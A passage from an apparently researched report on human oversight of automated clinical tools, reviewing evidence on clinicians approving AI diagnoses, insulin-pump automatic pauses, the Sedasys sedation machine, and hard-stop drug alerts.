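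The evidence on workload is less consistent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip checking a machine's advice when their mental workload is high. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave in to wrong AI advice about as often with time pressure as without it. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with a threshold at 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about which side of the threshold the sample was on. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement 29 times, so the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good in this task. Time pressure did make their estimates less accurate. The numbers were too small for the researchers to run their planned statistical tests.

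Rare errors are probably harder to catch, because people adjust to what they expect to see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than in ordinary screening. Without AI, they detected a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening assessments had, and raised more false alarms. If the same thing happens in approval work, reviewers will object less readily as errors become rarer. With AI support, the radiologists missed more cancers, as their sensitivity fell by 7% while their reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

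A trial in lung pathology is more encouraging about rare errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that 120 of the 5,264 predictions shown to pathologists were wrong, about 2.3%. Pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 cases. That count leaves out samples they would also have misread without the AI, so they did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors.

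Whether the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the machine's could also matter. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so, which gave them an answer of their own to defend when CORA was wrong. But it also made them defend wrong answers, and they rejected CORA's correct advice in 36% of the cases where they needed it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that gave doctors AI advice either as a first or as a second opinion. Both orders improved overall diagnostic accuracy compared with conventional resources, but one could still be much better than the other for catching errors.

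Having the system explain its recommendations is a popular remedy, but it has a poor record of helping people catch errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when visual explanations were included. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that users defer more when an output is harder to check independently. A good explanation would therefore need to make checking easier, for example by showing the kidney test result behind a dose. An explanation that only makes the dose sound reasonable could make errors harder to catch.

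These experiments are weak evidence about reviewers who have information the AI lacks, such as a family doctor who has met the patient. In a written case, the doctor and the AI are typically given the same facts, much as they would be when the doctor approves proposals from a remote queue.

### Approving an AI's diagnosis and plan

Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested something closer to a working approval step in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). They adapted AMIE, Google's medical dialogue system, to interview patients by text without giving any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient the probable diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor sees both drafts and the full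 transcript, can edit the drafts, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, twenty experienced doctors reviewed drafts without knowing whether an AI or a clinician had written them. They approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When clinicians wrote the drafts, editing improved the diagnoses in 10 scenarios for one group of clinicians and 12 for the other.

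The AI's drafts may have left less to improve. An automated rater judged the leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of the AI's scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two groups of clinicians. But the AI's leading diagnosis was still wrong in about 11 scenarios, and the doctors withheld only four messages, so some of the messages they approved probably contained a wrong diagnosis.

The doctors were better at catching errors of fact. The system sometimes invented or misreported details of the interview, about as often as the clinicians misremembered them, and the reviewers consistently corrected its mistakes. The transcript was on the same screen, so they could check a claimed symptom against what the patient had written, but they had no such reference for the diagnosis. An approval step may therefore work well for errors of fact and poorly for errors of judgement, and a single overall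 catch rate would hide the difference.

Vedadi and colleagues planted no errors, so their study gives no catch rate of either kind. The reviewers were also at a disadvantage because they had no training in the task and could not question the patient themselves. In interviews, some said they wanted more ways to escalate a case. The independent doctors thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, but they may have applied different standards from the reviewers. The clearest benefit was that reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

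### When the software checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool reviews clinicians' decisions instead of clinicians reviewing the AI's. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, decide on the diagnosis and treatment. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It uses GPT-4o and runs in the background as the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green mark means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

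Penda gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The warnings alone did little in the early weeks. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, and the share was almost the same among clinicians who could not see the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their response to warnings compared with their peers'. The unresolved share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The best clinicians stopped leaving any red warnings unresolved, but the worst got worse again towards the end.

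Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of visits that triggered a red warning on the first check fell from 45% to 35%. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, perhaps because the clinicians still made every decision themselves and the software corrected them.

The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Patients' reports of how they felt a week later did not differ significantly between the two groups. Penda also reviewed two deaths that the right response to a warning might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician did have it. The tool had recommended oxygen, but at that stage red warnings did not always appear, and nobody knows whether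 the clinician saw them.

Readers have reason to treat the error figures cautiously. The physicians judged errors from written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the same care look better. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

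Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

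An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since so few warnings were bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to act fully on good advice.

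Clinicians trusted a machine too much in the experiments with planted errors, but in Nairobi they mostly heeded it too little, as staff also do when they bypass drug alerts. One difference is that the Nairobi clinicians had already made their decisions, and often explained them to the patient, when the warning arrived. Korom and colleagues found in early tests that clinicians were uncomfortable going back on a plan they had just announced. People may tend to keep whatever is already in front of them, whether that is their own plan or, at an approval step, the machine's draft.

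### A thousand proposals a day

Suppose a health system's AI makes 1,000 proposals a day and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they stop 12 and let 8 through. At 30 seconds per proposal, the review takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, a full working day for one person with no breaks. At two minutes per proposal, it takes over 33 hours, which would require at least four full-time reviewers.

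These numbers are invented, but the experiments suggest how much the result could vary. If the reviewers handled wrong suggestions only as well as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, 11 of the 20 errors would get through. If they did only as well as the inexperienced radiologists, 16 would.

As the system improves, a reviewer spends more time for each error she catches. The table uses the same assumed catch rate of 60% and review time of 30 seconds per proposal.

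| Proposals that are wrong | Errors a day | Stopped | Let through | Review time per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 42 minutes |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | nearly 14 hours |

The 60% catch rate is probably too high for the bottom row, where a reviewer would see about one wrong proposal a day among a thousand. Reviewers can also refuse good proposals by mistake. If they refuse just 2% of the good proposals in the top row, they will turn down about 20 a day while stopping 12 bad ones.

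Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. They will catch fewer in practice because both read the same persuasive draft, and a citation that misleads the first reviewer will often mislead the second.

The health system could instead spend the same 8 hours and 20 minutes on the 100 riskiest proposals, at five minutes each, which is long enough to open the patient's record. If those proposals contain 16 of the 20 errors, reviewers would need to catch 12 of those 16 errors, or 75%, to match the original result. The other four errors would go out unreviewed.

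### What would settle the question

Nearly all the evidence that clinicians accept wrong advice comes from simulations, in which participants read written cases or old scans, or dealt with actors. Nobody could be hurt, and participants knew they were being studied. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used static written cases or structured tasks. The experiments that planted errors gave wrong advice in 30% to 50% of cases, far more often than should happen in practice. This may have made participants more alert, so real catch rates could be lower. But a doctor responsible for a real patient may take more care than a volunteer with six cases and a time limit.

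The Penda studies involved real patients, but they measured responses to warnings, not approval of an AI's proposals. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial in real care, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes showed no detectable sign that they had adopted the chatbot's assessments. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many wrong assessments the specialists would have caught.

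A trial that measured only patients' health would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement in a setting like Penda's, according to epocrates. Measuring the catch rate is much more practical, because the trial outlined earlier, which inserts known errors into a real approval queue, needs only about 96 wrong proposals. If 2% of proposals were wrong, the health system in the example would reach that number in five days. At 0.1%, it would take over three months, which is also long enough to see whether reviewers' attention fades.

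The existing experiments suggest some additions to that design. Researchers should count the good proposals that reviewers refuse, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians lost more by refusing good proposals than they gained by catching errors. They should insert errors of fact and errors of judgement separately, and have some reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. An expert panel should also check a random sample of approved proposals for the AI's own errors, which may be more convincing than the inserted ones. Prescribing pilots such as Utah's can report how often doctors agree with the AI, but that rate can't replace these measurements, because a doctor who approves everything without reading it will agree every time.

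## Does an automatic pause protect patients? Insulin pumps and sedation

An approval step does not help a patient who is asleep when the danger begins. Many insulin pumps therefore pause automatically when glucose falls too low, and several trials have tested whether this protects wearers. Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during bowel and stomach examinations, also paused automatically. The evidence on Sedasys is weaker because its main trial did not isolate the effect of the pause and its maker withdrew the machine in 2016.

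### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. The amount they need changes with meals, exercise, illness and sleep. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, and taking none can cause ketoacidosis. An overdose can lower glucose enough to kill within hours. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* notes that low glucose lasting two to four hours may cause seizures. The body's defences against low glucose are weaker at night, and a person who has lost consciousness cannot respond to an alarm.

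In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm compares the readings with a target and calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. Some of the insulin is a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and the rest comes in larger doses at meals. Most systems adjust the basal insulin without the user's approval but rely on the user to enter each meal and confirm the dose for it.

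The pump has a maximum rate and a target glucose level. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes a trial in which the target was 120 mg/dl and users could temporarily raise it to 150. A reading below 70 mg/dl counts as low.

An insulin pump stops giving background insulin when glucose is low or the algorithm predicts that it soon will be. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump has no readings to guide adjustments, so it returns to a preset background rate.

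The pause has a time limit because a long one could cause ketoacidosis, though a short interruption is usually tolerable because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. In early systems, according to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, a pump whose user did not respond stopped for up to two hours and then resumed at the programmed rate. Basal-IQ, a later program, can stop insulin for at most two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period, according to *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes*. If a faulty sensor read low all night, the wearer would still get background insulin for at least a fifth of the time.

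### Pausing when glucose is low

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested the simplest kind of pause in the ASPIRE In-Home trial, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They recruited 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. Everyone then wore a pump and a sensor for three months. For 121 of them, the pump stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a threshold, nearly always 70 mg/dl. The other 126 had to deal with low glucose themselves.

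People with the automatic pause had 1.5 night-time episodes a week, compared with 2.2 in the other group. A measure combining the depth and length of the episodes was 37.5% lower, and readings below 50 mg/dl were 57% less common at night. The pauses did not worsen overall glucose control. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, hardly changed in either group.

Four people without the pause had a severe episode, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, while nobody with the pause did. If the pause made no difference, all four would still have been in the comparison group about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. In one of the four cases, the lowest sensor reading was 76, so a pause set at 70 would not have started.

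Bergenstal and colleagues also examined 1,438 night-time pauses in the trial that ran for the full two hours without anyone intervening. By the end, glucose averaged 93 mg/dl, but a third of the readings were still below 70. Two hours after the insulin resumed, only 4% were below 70, while 26% were above 200, which is too high. Part of that rise would probably have happened without the pause, since four hours after a night-time episode began, glucose averaged 162 in the group with the pause and 140 in the group without it.

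A few hours of high glucose do much less harm than a seizure, provided the patient does not develop ketoacidosis, and nobody in either group did. In both groups, 0.2% of morning urine tests showed large amounts of ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. Most pauses were also far shorter than two hours. Half of the nighttime pauses ended within 12 minutes, probably because the alarm woke the wearer.

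The size of the benefit is uncertain. Medtronic, which makes the pump, funded the trial, and its employees helped analyse the data. The trial excluded people who had had more than one severe episode of low glucose in the previous six months, although they may need the pause most. The researchers also measured low glucose with the same sensors that triggered the pauses. If a sensor read too high, the pump would fail to pause and the data would not show the low glucose.

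### Pausing before glucose is low

Many people were still low after two hours without insulin, so it makes sense to stop it earlier. Basal-IQ stops background insulin when it predicts a reading below 80 mg/dl within 30 minutes, and restarts it once glucose stops falling. The 2018 PROLOG trial compared Basal-IQ with a pump and sensor without the automatic pause, in 103 people aged 6 to 72. *Lost in Translation* reports that Basal-IQ significantly reduced low glucose without a rebound to high levels.

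Other trials support the same conclusion. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies, ten of them randomised, of pausing insulin when glucose is low or predicted to become low. They included 1,130 participants. Manufacturers funded five of the trials, and three more received support in kind. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* concludes that pausing insulin at a low-glucose threshold reduces low glucose but slightly increases high glucose.

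*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, says that stopping insulin works too slowly to treat low glucose that has already begun. In pregnancy, most episodes come one and a half to four hours after a meal, when a large dose is already in the body and the pump cannot remove it. The statement also warns of "double treatment", in which a woman eats sugar while her pump is still withholding insulin. Each response is reasonable alone, but together they can raise her glucose too much. She therefore has to restart the background insulin as soon as her glucose is normal.

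### Giving more insulin as well as less

Basal-IQ can only withhold background insulin. Control-IQ, a later program for the same pump, also increases delivery when it predicts high glucose, according to *Control-IQ Technology Positively Impacts Patient Reported Outcome Measures and Glycemic Control*. This gives the software much more authority, because an unnecessary increase can cause dangerously low glucose, the emergency that the pause is meant to prevent.

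Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ in 2019 in 168 people aged 14 or over. Some used it for six months, while the others used a pump and sensor without automated control. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the Control-IQ group's time in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, or by about 2.4 hours a day. The comparison group stayed at 59%. Control-IQ users also spent less time with low glucose, and every participant completed the trial.

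*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* later combined seven randomised trials and found a similar gain in time in range of 11.75 percentage points (confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97). Low glucose during the day fell by only 0.22 points, which could have been due to chance. So most of the extra time in range must have come from less high glucose, which a pump that can only pause cannot treat. This supports wider authority, at least where a sensor measures the result every few minutes.

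Serious harm is too rare for these trials to measure well. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a 13-week trial in 102 children aged two to six. There were two episodes of severe low glucose among the 68 children assigned to Control-IQ and one among the 34 in standard care, which is the same rate. The Control-IQ group also had the trial's only case of ketoacidosis. One case is too little evidence to judge whether automation raises the risk, but a pump that protects a child from too much insulin must also deliver enough to prevent ketoacidosis.

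Researchers are now trying to remove the remaining approval step, which is at meals. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) studied 26 adults, comparing standard insulin therapy with a system that needs no mealtime doses from the user. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin and are generally less prone to severe low glucose, so success with them would not establish that removing the mealtime step is safe in type 1.

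### When the automation stops

Automatic control stops fairly often, though usually not for long in total. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analysed a year of data from 9,451 users. The median user spent 94.2% of the time in automatic mode and about an hour and 24 minutes a day outside it. A quarter of users were outside it for more than two hours and 20 minutes a day. These shares did not change significantly over the year, so users were not gradually giving up on the automation. However, the analysis covered only people with more than 12 months of data after starting, so it would miss anyone who quit sooner.

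Lost sensor readings may explain most of the gaps in automatic control. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports on a 36-participant crossover trial of another automated system, in which automatic control ran 90.2% of the time and sensor readings were available 91.6% of the time.

When the signal is lost, the user has to take over from the algorithm by measuring glucose with a finger-prick, correcting high readings and replacing the sensor if it has failed. A person who is awake can do this, although someone who has relied on automation for years may be out of practice. A sleeping user gets the preset insulin rate, without the low-glucose pause, which depends on the same sensor. The harm depends on how well the preset rate suits that night and whether an alarm wakes the user, and figures for time in automatic mode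 don't measure either.

### How Sedasys paused

Propofol is a sedative that works quickly and wears off within minutes, but too much can stop a patient breathing. Its US label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. For a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, the usual alternative was a benzodiazepine and an opioid. A nurse gave these under the direction of the doctor doing the examination. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed Sedasys so that these nurses and doctors could give propofol instead.

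FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine and the clinician shared control. The clinician chose the infusion rate, but the starting rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and three minutes had to pass between increases. The machine regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset and restricted increases according to the response. It could reduce or stop the infusion by itself, but only the clinician could raise the rate.

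The machine had different responses to different warning signs:

| Warning sign | What Sedasys did |
|---|---|
| Oxygen starting to fall, or breathing slowing | Suspended propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the alarm cleared |
| Dangerously low oxygen, or no breathing | Stopped propofol until a clinician restarted it |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm and left the infusion unchanged |

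In the last row, the designers left the decision to the doctor because the right response is uncertain. Low blood pressure can come from a nerve reflex that the examination sets off, and then less propofol may not be what the patient needs.

The pause also had a gap, because it stopped the infusion but not the extra doses that clinicians could give by pressing a button. Only a 90-second wait between doses could block these. If the patient had stopped breathing or had low oxygen, the machine warned the clinician but still allowed the dose. This mattered because clinicians gave extra doses in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial, and those doses made up 27% of the propofol.

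### What the Sedasys trial found

The trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight centres in 2007. Nurse-and-doctor teams sedated 496 of them with Sedasys and 504 with the usual drugs. The trial excluded people with diagnosed sleep apnoea or a body-mass index of 35 or more, who are at higher risk of breathing problems.

| Result | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen during colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
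| No breathing for over 30 seconds during colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 12 (2.4%) | 5 (1.0%) |

The main outcome combined how often, how far and how long oxygen saturation fell below 90%. The Sedasys group's average was less than a fifth of the other group's for colonoscopy. It was also lower for examinations of the stomach and gullet, but that difference was not statistically significant. No Sedasys patient died or was admitted to hospital during the trial.

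These results do not show that the pause protected anyone. Sedasys patients received a different drug from the comparison group, and the machine also raised their oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute when saturation fell below 96%. The trial required only a minimum of 2 litres a minute for the comparison group. Extra oxygen can keep saturation up in a patient who is breathing poorly, and interruptions in breathing were about equally common in both groups. The oxygen supply may therefore account for much of the benefit. To isolate the pause's effect, researchers would have had to compare propofol from the same machine with the automatic pause on and off.

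The difference in over-sedation could be due to chance, since there were only 17 cases in total. FDA was still worried about it, because a deeply sedated patient may need someone to open the airway or assist breathing, and stopping the drug does neither.

### Approval, objections and withdrawal

In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approving Sedasys, a computer-assisted propofol sedation system, with conditions. AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the agency refused approval and the company appealed. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, the society had objected to the lack of safety data, limits in how the machine measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide,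 and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. Anaesthetists stood to lose work to the machine, but FDA reviewers shared the concern about patients becoming too deeply sedated.

FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 with these restrictions:

- it was for healthy adults or those with mild illness, having a colonoscopy or an examination of the stomach and gullet
- the person giving the sedation needed training in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing
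- a professional trained in general anaesthesia had to be on site and immediately available

The device's labelling added that whoever managed the sedation should take no part in the examination itself.

FDA also ordered two studies to determine whether it could lift the requirement for an anaesthesia professional. In the first, with 866 patients, one confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would have kept the requirement in place. In the second, with 7,430 patients, two rescues by an anaesthesia professional would have kept it in place, or one if poor training was to blame. The studies were to test the staff as well as the machine, which makes sense because the pause only gives staff time to act.

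Ethicon abandoned Sedasys in March 2016 and denied that safety was a reason, as Gapinski (2016) reports. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider, but a hospital could still lose money by using it. Insurers typically paid the anaesthesia provider separately, whereas the cost of Sedasys came out of the facility's fixed payment for the examination. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California cut back its use to selected patients because of the cost of disposable parts and the longer set-up time. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures, and its head of gastroenterology said the company's decision was "driven purely by economics".

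SEDASYS had one serious recall, in 2015. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes it to disinfecting methods outside the instructions, which had degraded the control unit's plastic. The recall did not concern how the device controlled sedation.

Safety restrictions also made the machine harder to sell. Limiting it to healthier patients shrank the market, and requiring an anaesthesia professional on site removed part of the reason to buy it. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* gives "no market demand" as the root cause of the failure and lists the anaesthesiologists' opposition under that heading. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the pause was unsafe, though one hospital's satisfaction with the machine does not establish that the pause was safe.

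### When an automatic pause is safe

Pausing an insulin pump works because one measurement shows the danger, less insulin is the right response, and the patient can go without background insulin for a couple of hours. Sedasys only partly met these conditions. Less propofol is the right response when a patient stops breathing, and the examination can usually wait. But the machine had to interpret several vital signs, and for some of them the designers could not say in advance whether to reduce the drug. Its patients also needed skilled help within minutes if the pause was not enough.

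Many other care tasks lack at least one of these features:

| Task | Does a timely measurement reveal the danger? | Is the safe direction known? | Can the patient tolerate a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background insulin, low glucose | Yes, every few minutes | Yes, less insulin | Yes, for about two hours |
| Propofol for colonoscopy | Mostly | For breathing, but not always for blood pressure | Yes, if skilled help is close |
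| Norepinephrine in shock | Yes, if the pressure sensor works | Usually | No |
| Warfarin | Only at occasional blood tests | Only once a test result is in | For a short time, with a risk of clots |
| Chatbot support in a mental health crisis | No reliable one | Often not | Often not |

The fallback for norepinephrine has to keep the treatment going during a pause. With warfarin, the main difficulty is measurement. A system could pause on a dangerous clotting result, but the patient may have been at risk for weeks before the test. Most repeat prescriptions have the same problem, because a new illness or a failing kidney may produce no data until somebody examines the patient.

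In a mental health crisis, software has to infer the danger from what a person writes. Continuing to reply may make matters worse, but stopping may leave the person alone in the crisis. A pause is safe only if a human can take over at once. Social care has a similar problem with less urgent tasks. If software that schedules home visits stops, an elderly man may get no lunch and no medication. A better fallback is to keep to the last schedule a manager confirmed, much as an insulin pump that loses its sensor returns to a preset rate.

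## Does blocking an action cause harm? Drug orders and infusion pumps

A hard stop prevents an action before it happens, whereas an automatic pause interrupts a treatment already under way. A hard stop can protect a patient from a dangerous order, but it can also delay treatment for a patient who needs something unusual. Hospitals have long placed such limits on their own staff, in the software doctors use to order drugs and in the pumps nurses program.

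### Stops in ordering software

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software checks it against the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and shows an alert if the order breaks a rule. Yale researchers quoted in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* say 6% to 8% of all orders trigger an alert. If the alert is a soft stop, the doctor can proceed just by acknowledging it or giving a reason.

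Some hard stops can be overridden. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) includes alerts that a third party, such as a pharmacist, can lift. Penn Medicine uses the term "nearly hard stop" for an alert that clinicians can override only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs the order.

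### The warfarin trial

Warfarin is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial in which they and their colleagues tried to stop clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals from prescribing the drugs together. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who did this, but some continued.

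The trial began in August 2006 and included 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training. Half kept the usual phone calls, and the other half got a nearly hard stop, a pop-up message that the software could not process the order. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacist or by entering on screen that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

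The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. It approved the trial on the condition that the researchers check for harm every month.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The stop succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57%). In the comparison group, where the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it, the figure was 20 of 148 (13.5%). The stop worked best in the first three months and then steadily became less effective, although the groups still differed at the end.

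Ten minutes is a crude measure, because a pharmacist who phoned after 15 minutes and persuaded the doctor to cancel would have counted as a failure. The measure may also have understated the stop's effect. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 reorders in the group with the stop were for warfarin. But under the alert's instructions, clinicians could order warfarin once they had discontinued the antibiotic, so some of the 78 may have been placed in line with those instructions.

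The monthly checks found four patients whose treatment the stop had disrupted:

- one waited three days for the antibiotic
- one, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as preventive treatment
- one waited a day for warfarin
- one waited three days for warfarin

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, about a month early.

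The alert appeared for 52 patients in the intervention group. If the four patients whose treatment was delayed or missed were among them, that is one in 13, which is a lot for a safety measure. But nobody knows whether the stop did more harm than good, because the trial measured its main risk much better than its main benefit. Strom and Schinnar point out that the researchers had not reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many were harmed.

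Some patients also need both drugs. Penn Medicine says about 300 of its patients a year receive the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV. A hard stop is easier to defend when an exception is unlikely to be right, as when a clinician orders isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient.

### How often clinicians bypass a warning

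Clinicians bypass most soft stops. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and calculated a pooled bypass rate of 79.8% (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The review has not yet been peer reviewed, but its estimate fits the earlier literature. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found bypass rates from 46% to 96% across 23 studies of various alerts.

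A bypass is justified if the order is right for the patient despite the warning, either because the danger isn't real or because the doctor has a good reason to accept it. For example, the software may warn of a penicillin allergy in a woman who has taken penicillin three times without a reaction since the allergy was recorded. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors usually judged this from patients' charts and published guidelines. They considered 63% to 100% of bypassed allergy alerts justified, but only 14% to 57% of bypassed alerts about drugs that are risky for older people.

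The share of bypassed drug-interaction alerts judged justified ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of this variation probably reflects differences in the standard used and in which interactions set off the alerts. Two studies in the review covered intensive care units during overlapping months of 2016, but Wong and colleagues judged 82% of the bypassed alerts justified and Rehr and colleagues judged none justified. The most common reason doctors gave for a bypass was that they would monitor the patient, so the safety of those bypasses depends on the monitoring that follows.

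All five studies that looked for harm to patients found more of it after unjustified bypasses. This does not establish that alerts prevent harm overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with the alerts, but the interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so there may have been no benefit.

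*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, is more positive. Nearly all the studies found better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health found an improvement. But the review covers many other kinds of alert, including warnings about doses and laboratory results, which may be more useful than the average interaction warning. It also reports that surgical infections rose after one hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

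### Hard stops compared with soft stops

Hard stops usually change behaviour more than soft stops. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, and most reported improvements. Only four compared the two directly, and the hard stop worked better in three. None compared how often patients came to harm, according to TechTarget.

The review also found that staff worked around the stops. At one hospital, clinicians avoided a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained hard stops. In another study, researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Many doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment the fastest way they could, even when this produced contradictory records. A false entry may be worse than avoiding the stop, because the next clinician may rely on it.

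The share of justified bypasses largely determines whether a hard stop is worth its delay cost. Suppose 100 soft alerts appear and clinicians bypass 80. If a share $p$ of those bypasses is justified, replacing the soft stop with a hard one prevents $80(1-p)$ wrong orders but delays $80p$ right ones. With $H$ as the average harm from a wrong order and $D$ as the average harm from delaying a right one, the hard stop is better when

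$$(1-p)H > pD$$

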